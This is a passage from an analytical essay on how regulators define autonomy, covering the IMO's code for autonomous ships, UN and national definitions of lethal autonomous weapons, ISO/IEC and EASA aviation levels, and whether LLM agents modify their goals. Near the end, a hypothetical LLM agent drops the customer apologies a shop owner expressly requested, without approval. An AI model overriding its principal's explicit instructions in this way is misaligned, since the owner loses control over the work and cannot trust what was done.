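4. a fully autonomous ship

When the review ended in 2021, IMO still expected to write a code suitable for all four degrees of autonomy, but the adopted Code does not contain them. *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (Shahbakhsh, 2026) argues that IMO moved on from the degrees by adopting the Code, and the Code's text supports this. Still, Ships & Ports' *IMO Unveils First Global Rulebook for Autonomous Ships* reports that IMO has defined four levels "under the new framework". *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*, a note by the law firm Hill Dickinson, also presents four levels as the scheme IMO uses for regulatory purposes.

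The degrees mix up who makes the decisions, where that person is, and whether anyone is on board. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, an insurer's guide, describes Degree 1 as covering ships on which some operations may be unsupervised at times, with seafarers ready to take control. The cargo ship in the example is therefore at Degree 1, as is a ship whose computer only suggests routes. An uncrewed ship steered by joystick from shore is at Degree 3, although its software decides less than the cargo ship's. IMO warned in 2018 that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship could be at more than one during a single voyage, but degrees numbered one to four are easy to mistake for a ranking.

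The Code uses "modes of operation" instead. Each mode is defined by whether functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether there are people on board. Its description must identify which agents perform and supervise the functions and where they are. The mode can change between phases of a voyage, under procedures set out in the Concept of Operations. This is less convenient for a port authority, which can no longer refer to "Degree 3 ships" and has to read the table. That seems acceptable, since the table gives information the authority would have had to ask for anyway.

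### Friedman's objection

The Code requires substantial human oversight of autonomous ships. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand a system's outputs, supervise it and override it. They should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions. Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, and who may be ashore only if nobody is on board.

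In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) objects that these requirements seem to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under the Code. Friedman worked from a late draft, but the adopted text keeps those provisions.

The objection depends partly on a loose reading of the definition. Friedman describes autonomous ships as having systems that work "without human assistance or interaction". IMO (2026) is not much more careful in its announcement of the Code, which refers to technology that can "control actions without human intervention". The definition concerns only who *determines* the action under specified conditions. In the example, the software determined the turn. The officer could have cancelled it, but having that power without using it does not count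 as intervening. The Code also defines "override" as taking over functions "under autonomous or remote operation", which would make no sense if the possibility of an override prevented a function from being autonomous.

By the same reasoning, a decision to turn is not autonomous if the software needs the officer's approval first, because a person intervenes in it. If the software turns unless the officer objects, the decision is autonomous whenever the officer stays silent. Under the Code, people should also be able to verify decisions the system initiates, "as appropriate". If a flag state took this to mean checking every turn beforehand, no steering would be autonomous, and Friedman's worry would be justified.

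Voyage planning is a better example for Friedman than steering. The Code lists it among the functions that can be autonomous, yet the system should not be able to use a voyage plan until the master has verified and approved it, so a person always makes the final decision. The two provisions are consistent only if software that gathers charts and drafts a route counts as autonomous for those stages alone. The wording allows this, because a "control action" can be acquiring or analysing information. But this reading makes autonomous planning hard to tell apart from the decision support on a conventional ship.

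The duty to be "always able and prepared" to take over is also unclear. It might mean that someone has to watch continuously, or only that a qualified person must be within reach and get enough warning. The Code supports both readings, because operators should have "ample time" to understand a situation before assuming responsibility, but the means of override should also allow them to take control of navigation immediately. The Code lets one remote operations centre run several ships, so the choice of reading could determine how many people a shipping company has to employ.

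Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a car is not travelling "autonomously" if a person is watching it and is ready to intervene at once. Under the MASS Code, collision avoidance remains an autonomous function even if an officer watches the software in this way. A lawyer who moves from cars to ships therefore cannot assume that adding a supervisor changes a system's classification. The EU's AI Act is closer to the Code, since it also requires human oversight of some autonomous systems.

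Friedman also asks whether a remote operations centre can itself be autonomous, with systems on board and ashore communicating without people. The Code is unclear on this. It defines a remote operator as a qualified person, and a centre should have qualified staff, but an agent may be software and may be ashore. A program that steers a ship from an office would meet the definitions of both "autonomous" and "remote operation", which is any operation from outside the ship. The Code treats these as alternative modes, so two flag states could fill in the same record differently.

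The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats marine pollution as something humans cause, and Friedman points out that a spill caused directly by technology might fall outside that definition. Friedman accepts that keeping a responsible human could help solve this problem, despite the conceptual difficulty.

### Voluntary now, binding from 2032 at the earliest

The Code took effect on July 1, 2026, but no state has to apply it yet, so most of its provisions use "should". It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable.

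IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of the Code and a new chapter of SOLAS by July 1, 2030, and to bring both into force on January 1, 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that several delegations considered these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept to the plan. Before then, IMO wants governments to collect evidence on how the voluntary Code works during an "experience-building phase". The group ran out of time to design that phase in May and left it for the committee's December 2026 session.

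The drafters need to settle whether to keep the clause that applies the Code only where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. The clause does little harm while the Code is voluntary. In a mandatory version, it would let a flag state keep a ship with self-steering software outside the Code altogether by deciding that an existing rule was good enough.

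## Weapons: selecting and engaging targets without a human

Recent definitions of an autonomous weapon mostly depend on whether it finds, chooses and attacks targets by itself, not on how it moves. That leaves open what counts as choosing. A sailor who lays a mine decides to attack ships but not which one, while a gunner who locks a missile onto a particular tank has already chosen the target, and the missile only has to reach it. Governments have argued for more than a decade about the weapons between these two cases, and in September 2026 they agreed on a working definition at the United Nations.

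### Three national definitions

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting means determining that an individual target or a specific group of targets is to be attacked. An "operator-supervised" weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A "semi-autonomous" weapon is intended to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator selects which targets to attack.

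These definitions classify a weapon as autonomous by what it can do, but as semi-autonomous by what its makers intend it to do. Some missiles, for example, lock on only after launch. The seeker switches on near the target's expected position and homes in on what it finds there, which might be something the operator never chose. The directive still treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if its crew use tactics that make the chosen target the only one likely to be in view, though with careless tactics the same missile is hard to tell apart from an autonomous one.

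The main consequence of the label is an extra review. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The definition can be broad because it triggers only a review, and because the drafters could exempt familiar weapons.

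A 2011 British Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft set a far higher bar. It required an autonomous system to be able to understand "higher level intent and direction" and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. A system that followed rules and lacked a human level of situational understanding was only automated. To count as autonomous, an aircraft told to keep a convoy safe would have had to work out whether to scout ahead, distract an attacker or open fire. An aircraft that only searched for enemy radars and destroyed them unaided would not have qualified. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the British definition clearly out of step with those of other governments.

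The British test is also hard to apply, because an examiner can observe how an aircraft responds to an order but not whether it understood the order. LLM agents now routinely turn loosely worded goals into a series of steps, so a test that excluded every machine in 2011 might exclude fewer today, depending on what "understanding" means.

China's 2018 paper to the UN's expert group listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

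- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate, because it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as autonomous, fitting an off switch takes it outside the definition. Few commanders would want the weapons that remain, and the law of armed conflict already largely forbids them because it prohibits indiscriminate attacks. China announced in the same month that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under this definition a ban would have restricted China very little. A 2022 Chinese paper separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and kept much the same five characteristics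 for the unacceptable kind, which at least left room for rules on the rest.

### From the December 2025 draft to paragraph 25

The UN negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

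The December 18 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if an operator sets the target's parameters, or if an army uses it only to damage objects.

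Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the Chair restored the word "identify" in this draft and added the sentence about parameters to calm fears that the word would narrow the definition. The fears were reasonable because a weapon has to perform all three functions to qualify. A government could say that the person who typed in a description of a tank had done the identifying, and that the weapon was therefore not autonomous. Some observers doubted that the added sentence was enough.

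By the group's last session, which opened on August 31, 2026, the definition had become paragraph 25 of a draft report, and the sentence about parameters had grown into two rules. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, shows delegates reading out the rules and arguing over them. The inclusion rule says a weapon is still covered when a human only designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The exclusion rule removes a weapon from the definition if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or the "specific group of targets".

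Pakistan's delegate explained how the exclusion could remove weapons that the definition is meant to cover. Armed forces usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If "all vehicles that look like this" counts as a specific group, the definition leaves out a munition that roams a wide area and selects its own targets, although such munitions are the reason the negotiating group exists. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was likewise concerned that "tanks in general" could count as a specific group, and wanted the text to say "group of specific targets". Russia refused that wording. The Chair also resisted it, because it would treat each member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" pointless.

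South Africa proposed that the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon should require it to "positively" identify its target. The aim was more certainty and accountability, but the word would probably have the opposite effect. A weapon that often mistakes buses for tanks arguably cannot positively identify anything, so the least reliable weapons would have the best claim to be exempt. Nobody wants a product to qualify as a lethal autonomous weapon, whereas shipowners have a reason to get their systems verified under the MASS Code.

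Delegates also disagreed about how many machines make up one weapon. Russia wanted the text to cover systems whose sensors, command equipment and weapons are separate units. The United States disliked the term "functionally integrated" but proposed wording with a similar effect, covering components whose integrated functions enable the system as a whole to identify, select and engage targets. If a drone spots a vehicle, a computer elsewhere selects it and a distant launcher fires, a state should not be able to escape the definition because no single component does all three.

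### Capability, not purpose

Several governments wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon is for. China wanted it to say that these systems are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. India also preferred "designed to" but did not insist on it. SAE uses the same design test for cars. Switzerland objected that defining weapons this way would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

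An older agreement under the same convention, the protocol on incendiary weapons, gives some support to the Swiss view. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. White phosphorus shells can do both, but a government can say that it designed them to make smoke. India correctly argued that "designed to" is different from and safer than "primarily designed to", since a secondary purpose would count, but the maker would still be the one describing the weapon's purposes.

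On September 4, before the group adopted its report, the Chair put an understanding of paragraph 25 on record. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, which is also automatic and unofficial, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. On this reading, the definition does not depend on what a system was designed to do or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals to make it depend on such criteria but had not adopted them. Only Türkiye spoke afterwards, and its delegate did not dispute the Chair's reading.

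The Chair said that capability also governs "the manner of engagement". This presumably settles an argument about lethality. The United States and India wanted the definition to mention lethal force, and Russia wanted it to mention causing death to a person. France and Switzerland wanted to leave such words out, partly because the law of armed conflict does not define lethality. On the Chair's reading, the definition covers a weapon that can kill even when its users aim it at an empty radar station.

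The Chair also told Pakistan and the ICRC that a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category or class, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still meets the definition.

This is clearer than the text alone, but hard cases remain. If an officer studies drone footage of twelve tanks in a valley and sends a weapon to attack them, the target is a specific group. If the officer orders an attack on "any tank in the valley" without having looked, the target is a class. But both orders may lead to attacks on the same twelve tanks, and a thirteenth may arrive while the weapon is in the air. Presumably the weapon may not attack the thirteenth under the first order, but it may be unable to distinguish it from the twelve the officer saw.

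The understanding is also less purely a capability test than the Chair's summary suggests, because whether the exclusion applies depends on what the personnel did before a particular attack. The same weapon may be excluded in one attack, when its crew assign it a particular ship, and covered in the next, when they tell it to hunt for any warship. A developer can be sure that a weapon is excluded only if it cannot attack anything except a target its crew have assigned. For other weapons, an investigator will need the orders and logs of the attack to tell whether the exclusion applies.

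Another difficulty is how much thought a person must give to a target in order to "determine" it. France's delegate said that systems with autonomy in only part of the targeting process fall outside the definition, because a human still does the rest. That seems to exempt software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. But an officer who approves each target without looking at the evidence, like the bank employee who signs refusals unread, has determined it only in a formal sense. The Chair's understanding does not cover this case.

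It is also unclear when a disabled function counts as a capability. A drone's software might be able to choose targets but have a setting that prevents it from firing until someone approves. It seems natural to call the drone capable of acting alone if a soldier can change that setting in the field, but probably not if the change requires new software from the manufacturer. Many cases will fall between these, and frequent updates will make them more common.

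### Four weapons under the definitions

The table applies each definition to ordinary versions of four weapons. The British note concerned aircraft, so its column extends the note's test to other weapons.

| Weapon | US directive | UK, 2011 | China, 2018 | UN paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine that recognises types of ship | Excluded by name | Automated | Not covered | Covered |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | Automated | Not covered | Covered |
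| Homing missile locked onto one target | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not covered | Not covered |
| Loitering munition that hunts for radars | Autonomous | Automated | Not covered | Covered |

None of the four meets the British or Chinese definition, because none can understand a commander's intent, as the British definition requires, or evolve, as the Chinese one requires. The mine comes closest to meeting China's criteria, since it acts on its own and its owner may have no way to stop it.

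A modern naval mine detects a ship's sound and magnetic field and explodes when they match a stored profile. The sailors who laid it chose a class of ship, so paragraph 25 seems to cover it. The paragraph less clearly covers an old contact mine, which explodes when something bumps into it and so hardly identifies a target. China argued on August 31 that the group should leave out long-existing weapons already governed by other international rules. Paragraph 25 expressly allows certain types to be excluded or included later, and mines are an obvious candidate for exclusion.

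A close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, uses radar to find incoming missiles, works out which ones threaten the ship and shoots at them. The crew switch on the automatic mode because they could not approve each shot in time. Under both the US directive and paragraph 25, the gun is autonomous in this mode, but the directive exempts it from the senior review. If the crew choose each target by hand, the exclusion in paragraph 25 applies, even though the gun still has an automatic mode.

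Whether paragraph 25 covers a homing missile depends on what the missile is sent to attack. The paragraph does not cover a missile locked onto one ship, or one sent against a formation that the crew have identified, even if the missile selects which ship to hit. It covers a missile that flies to a stretch of sea and attacks any ship matching a profile. China's delegate warned that the inclusion rule might bring missiles into the definition, and it does bring in this last kind.

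As Pakistan's delegate pointed out, paragraph 25 does not prohibit or permit anything by itself, and other paragraphs contain the prohibitions and restrictions. An army can keep a weapon that falls under the definition if it can use the weapon lawfully. This makes the broad definition tolerable, although Scharre and Horowitz's warning against definitions this broad would be a strong objection to a ban. Governments that own such missiles may still worry that a later treaty will use the same definition in a ban.

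A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it has something to attack. Paragraph 25 covers a munition that patrols an area and dives at any radar of a certain type, but not one whose operator watches its camera and picks out a vehicle. Brazil raised the less obvious case of a munition that is assigned one specific target and may search for it for hours or even days. The exclusion would exempt this munition because people chose the target.

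Brazil argued that this differs from an ordinary "fire and forget" missile, which reaches its target so soon that the crew still know roughly what they are attacking. After two days, the truck they chose may be standing outside a school. Brazil proposed that the exclusion apply only if personnel also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland supported this. The Chair's recorded understanding mentions neither time nor circumstances. Brazil identified a gap, but "circumstances" is so broad that ordinary missiles could lose the exclusion too, since no gunner controls everything that happens during the flight. A limit on how long the munition may search would address the problem more directly.

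### Limits on targets, time, area and number

The expert group had already called on states in its 2023 report to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft lists limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a system can undertake autonomously. These limits are meant to let the people responsible for a weapon anticipate and control its effects.

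A commander who sends out a loitering munition to destroy air-defence radars might restrict it to the signals of two military radar models, a square twenty kilometres across and a forty-minute flight. Staff can then check the square for civilian airports. That check will probably still be accurate when the munition strikes, but it would be much less reliable a week later. The number of engagements matters separately, because a munition with one warhead can hit only one wrong target, while a drone carrying six missiles could repeat the same error six times.

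These limits resemble a car's operational design domain, except that the commander sets new ones for each operation. Türkiye argued that a weapon may need some autonomy to finish its mission or defend itself after losing contact with its operators. Limits set before launch still apply when jamming cuts the radio link and a person can no longer supervise the weapon. Under the draft, the system should also not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and states should be able to deactivate it in time or fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

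The draft's weakness is that it gives no figures. An army can set a limit of forty minutes or two days and call either one appropriate to the context. A court could more easily find that a commander set no limit at all than that the limit was too loose. A fixed maximum would be easier to enforce, but it would be hard to choose one that suits both a missile defence gun and a minefield. During the revision of the draft on September 3, the Chair described one of the control measures as essentially the 2023 language with clarifications to make it operational, according to the United Nations transcript. The Chair was presumably referring to these limits.

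The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a stricter limit on the types of targets, restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a weapon may still attack it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. A tank is much less likely to change status. The December draft limited use to "military objects", and the ICRC complains that the drafters later removed this restriction.

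The ICRC also proposes a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" this way, so it would cover a weapon built to attack vehicles if soldiers reprogrammed it to target people.

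INHR, a non-governmental organisation that spoke on August 31, warned that "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out operations, might stay within their area and time limits while pursuing an objective in a way the commander never intended. It therefore asked for safeguards against goals drifting, and for ways to slow, pause or change an operation as well as end it. The four limits cap the damage from an unexpected plan without making the plan easier to foresee.

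### A definition without a treaty

The group adopted its final report by consensus early on September 5. All 128 member states agreed to it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch welcomed the definition and the requirement of human control and judgment but called the report significantly watered down. The final text dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States.

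Losing the references to design also matters for the definition, because paragraph 25 classifies weapons partly by what their makers have enabled them to do. Most of the remaining text concerns how armed forces use weapons, so the report offers little help to a manufacturer that wants to know what it has to build, test or document.

Türkiye joined the consensus with conditions. Its delegate said on September 4 that the report creates no new legal obligations, that paragraph 25 is only descriptive, and that human control does not have to be constant or direct. Türkiye also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Russia took a similar position at a meeting in September to prepare for the convention's review conference. The Russian delegate argued that existing law applies fully to these weapons, that they could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how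 to exercise human control, according to the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

At the same meeting, Austria said the report fell well below its expectations but wanted to begin treaty negotiations on the basis of it. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing law of war did not anticipate machines that make targeting decisions, and that without common rules each country will settle the difficult questions for itself. The hard cases under paragraph 25 strengthen the second argument, since two armies could classify the same missile differently and both cite the Chair.

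The review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news service Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block a mandate under the consensus rule. The United States favoured voluntary norms. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

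The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Under the compromise, any member state can still block a binding text when the two years are over.

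## ISO terminology and aviation: autonomy as changing one's own goal or domain

Under the definitions for ships and weapons, a machine can count as autonomous while doing exactly the job people gave it. The strictest definition in use is in ISO/IEC (2022), a vocabulary of AI terms numbered 22989, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It reserves "autonomous" for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is only "automated". The vocabulary's table of levels resembles SAE's levels for cars, but places autonomy above full automation. A car that could drive itself on every road would therefore not count as autonomous, because people would set its job and destination.

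The 2022 edition remains current, and CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 22989* (2023) made it a European standard. Like SAE's levels, it imposes no duties by itself. ISO and IEC wrote it to help people draft other standards and communicate, so the definition has practical effects only when a regulator uses it, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done.

### One robot under two ISO standards

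ISO 8373, the organization's robotics vocabulary, sets a much lower threshold for autonomy. The edition now in force, ISO (2021), defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A machine needs "a degree of autonomy" to count as a robot. A draft revision, ISO (2025), keeps this definition and gives a remotely operated arm as an example of a "robotic device" rather than a robot. It adds that the degree of autonomy depends on the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence from people.

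Both vocabularies use the word "intended" to define autonomy. In the robotics vocabulary, a machine is autonomous if it can perform its intended tasks by itself. In the AI vocabulary, it must be able to change its intended goal or domain of use.

A robot vacuum cleaner that learns which rooms get dirty is autonomous under the robotics vocabulary but automated under the AI vocabulary. The draft lists cleaning among the tasks of a service robot, and this one senses where it is, picks a route and cleans without help. It doesn't meet the AI vocabulary's definition of autonomy because its goal is still clean floors and its domain is still the inside of a home. Cleaning the kitchen more often than the bedroom changes its schedule but not its goal. It would be autonomous under the AI vocabulary if it could decide, unsupervised, to patrol the home for intruders instead.

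Modifying a domain is also different from leaving it. If the vacuum cleaner rolls through an open door onto the patio, it has left its intended domain by mistake. A survey drone approved to fly only in daylight modifies its domain if its software calculates from the camera data that the pictures are good enough at dusk, then extends the permitted flying hours without asking anyone. The drone may fly perfectly well at dusk.

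### EASA's levels

EASA defined its terms in a 2024 concept paper, which shows manufacturers what the agency is likely to expect before binding rules exist. "Automation" means using control systems and information technology to reduce the need for human input, typically for repetitive tasks. "Advanced automation" means using a system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. For "autonomy", EASA uses the goal-or-domain test from ISO/IEC 22989, which it credits.

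EASA's levels depend on authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without someone else's approval. Like the MASS Code, they draw on Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the pilot or other user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Sorting the information a pilot sees |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
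| 2A | Decides and acts, but the user can check every decision | Full | Continuing an automatic landing unless the pilot breaks it off |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user overrides it only when safety requires | Limited, after an alert | Drones in a fleet with one human supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A drone that has lost its link to the operator |

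In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that processes information in the background without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

The manufacturer must propose and justify a level, and EASA's instructions make a low level hard to defend. The level reflects the most the system can do when interacting with the user and stays the same throughout a flight. If in doubt, the manufacturer should assume the higher level. An email agent with an optional setting that lets it send messages unasked would be classified on that basis, even if most customers never turned the setting on. Under SAE's scheme, by contrast, a car's level changes with the feature the driver is using.

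None of these levels requires autonomy as EASA defines it. A Level 3B cargo drone could choose its route, avoid a storm and land with nobody watching, and it would still be an example of advanced automation if people had set its destination and limits. EASA does not keep to this strictly, since its concept paper mentions "autonomy" in connection with Level 3B. But EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says that autonomous products will probably need a further subdivision of Level 3, and perhaps a change to the EU AI Act's article on human oversight. It says the step to autonomy will most probably come after 2050. That estimate is based on the state of AI in 2023, so the technology may well arrive sooner, but the legal obstacle would remain.

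### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA has started to turn its guidance into rules. On November 10, 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation ran for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2, and that a second one, due in 2026, would fit the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list the second proposal at the end of April 2026, and the agency's September paper mentions only the first.

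Level 3 is still at the concept-paper stage. On June 3, 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by August 12. EASA (2026) says it covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the paper brings LLMs into scope but places artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any job, beyond what anyone can currently certify.

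The essay also describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human supervisor. The definition of autonomy excludes systems under external oversight but does not require the overseer to be human. Read literally, it would therefore exclude even an aircraft that flies with no person involved, if a separate program oversees it.

### The FAA's position

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* instead emphasizes the difference between "learned" AI, which is static, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as the magazine *Airways* explains. An inspector can apply this distinction by comparing the software before and after a month in service, which is much easier than finding out whether its goal has changed.

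Whether a system keeps learning after release is a separate question from whether it is autonomous. A heating controller that keeps learning a household's habits is learning AI, but its goal is fixed. An LLM agent whose model stays the same after release is learned AI, although it writes a new plan for every task. EASA is also concerned about learning in service, which its roadmap describes as incompatible with current certification processes, but its definition of autonomy does not include learning.

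The FAA also wants people to avoid personifying AI. Halldale's *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes the principle as "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The headline conflicts with EASA's example for Level 2B, in which the pilot and the virtual co-pilot share a set of goals. Taken literally, the FAA's principle would mean that only the pilot has goals, so the ISO/IEC definition would apply to nothing. The FAA's own *Safety Framework Aircraft Automation* treats the subject more practically, discussing how automation affects a pilot's workload and warning that it can add work in demanding situations such as failures.

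### Does an LLM agent modify its goal?

In aviation, people write the goal down long before the flight. EASA asks applicants for a document listing each user's goals and the main tasks that serve them. An LLM agent, by contrast, usually gets its goal from a sentence someone typed a few minutes earlier.

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to reduce complaints about late deliveries and to send an apology to every affected customer. The agent lists its sub-goals: find the courier that is late most often, compare other couriers' prices, draft a new contract, and send the apologies. Halfway through, it crosses out the apologies, noting that they would only remind people of the delay.

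One can reasonably argue that the agent has modified its goal. The definition refers to a "goal", not a final goal, and the items on the list are goals in the ordinary sense because the agent wrote them down and worked towards them. The owner chose only the last one. Another agent with the same instructions might have refunded every late order or hidden the complaints form, and the customers would care more about that choice than about the owner's original sentence. When the agent crossed out the apologies, it also abandoned something the owner had expressly asked for, without anyone's approval.

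The argument against counting sub-goals is that they serve a goal someone else set. EASA defines AI as technology that produces its outputs for a given set of "human-defined objectives", and such technology routinely plans how to reach an objective. A satnav that routes a driver over a particular bridge on the way to an address also has a sub-goal. If sub-goals counted, both the satnav and the vacuum cleaner that picks its next room would be autonomous, and most of the difference between the two ISO vocabularies would disappear.

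EASA's advice on classification supports this reading. The agency tells manufacturers to look at the high-level task rather than split the system into small functions, because splitting can produce too high a level. The advice concerns levels and not the definition of autonomy, but splitting up a goal would inflate the result in the same way. What happened to the apologies fits EASA's term "unintended behaviour", which means unexpected operation contrary to the intended functionality. On this view, an agent that skips part of its job has a defect and has not changed its goal.

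The case against counting sub-goals as a change of goal is clearly stronger. The dropped task is harder to classify. The agent skipped the apologies to reduce complaints, so it ranked one part of its instructions above another, which looks more like a bad interpretation than a new goal. If it had abandoned the complaints and started redesigning the shop's website because that seemed more worthwhile, it would have replaced its goal. A court could ask whether the agent's work still served what the person had asked for.

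That question works badly when the instructions are vague. If the owner had typed "do whatever helps the business", the website would have served that goal as well as anything else, and almost nothing the agent did would have counted as modifying it. The agents with the most freedom to choose their aims would then be the hardest to call autonomous. The domain of use raises the same problem, because an agent sold for any purpose at all has no set domain to modify. A legislature that adopted the definition would need to add that letting a system choose its goal counts as letting it modify that goal.

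The definition covers a system that is *capable* of modifying its goal, so an agent that can edit the file holding its standing instructions might qualify even if it has never done so. The developer could keep the agent from qualifying by locking the file.

The phrase "without external intervention, control or oversight" could mean that the system can change its goal without anyone's approval, or that nobody monitors the system at all. On the second reading, an agent is not autonomous if a manager reads its logs every evening. The MASS Code for ships takes something like the first reading, since it treats steering as autonomous even when an officer supervises it. But the ISO/IEC wording lists oversight separately from intervention, which favours the second, stricter reading.

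### Almost nothing certified would be autonomous

The main objection to the goal-or-domain test is that almost no product a regulator has approved would meet it. A driverless taxi, a ship that avoids collisions by itself and a munition that seeks out radars all pursue goals people set, in places people chose. Calling them all automated does little to help someone who wants to know which machines operate without a person.

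Defenders of the test can reply that this is its purpose. An authority certifies a system by comparing it with a declared job and declared conditions. The manufacturer of a machine-learning system must also show that the training and test data cover those conditions. If the system can then change its job or conditions, the evidence no longer describes the system in use. On this view, "autonomous" describes systems that present methods cannot certify, and the levels cover all other systems.

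The reply is convincing for EASA, whose requirements also apply to systems that are not autonomous. A manufacturer can't avoid them by arguing that its Level 3B drone is merely automated, because the Level 3B requirements apply either way. The reply would be weak for a law whose duties applied only to "autonomous" systems. Such a law would not cover most LLM agents that run unattended, and their developers could cite an international standard to argue that they are exempt.

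The definition would work better for a prohibition, such as one on aircraft that can rewrite their own operating limits, because it would not affect existing products. China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons shows the drawback of such a demanding definition, since it also required abilities that hardly any weapon has. On the stricter reading of "oversight", a manufacturer could avoid the prohibition by paying someone to watch.

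## The EU AI Act: autonomy as a low threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for autonomy than ISO/IEC 22989 does. Almost no certified machine is autonomous under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, but even a spam filter has enough autonomy to qualify as an "AI system" under the Act. The Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, forbids a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most systems alone. These rules apply only to products that meet the definition of an AI system. Separate rules in the Act cover general-purpose models, such as the LLMs inside agents.

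### The definition in Article 3(1)

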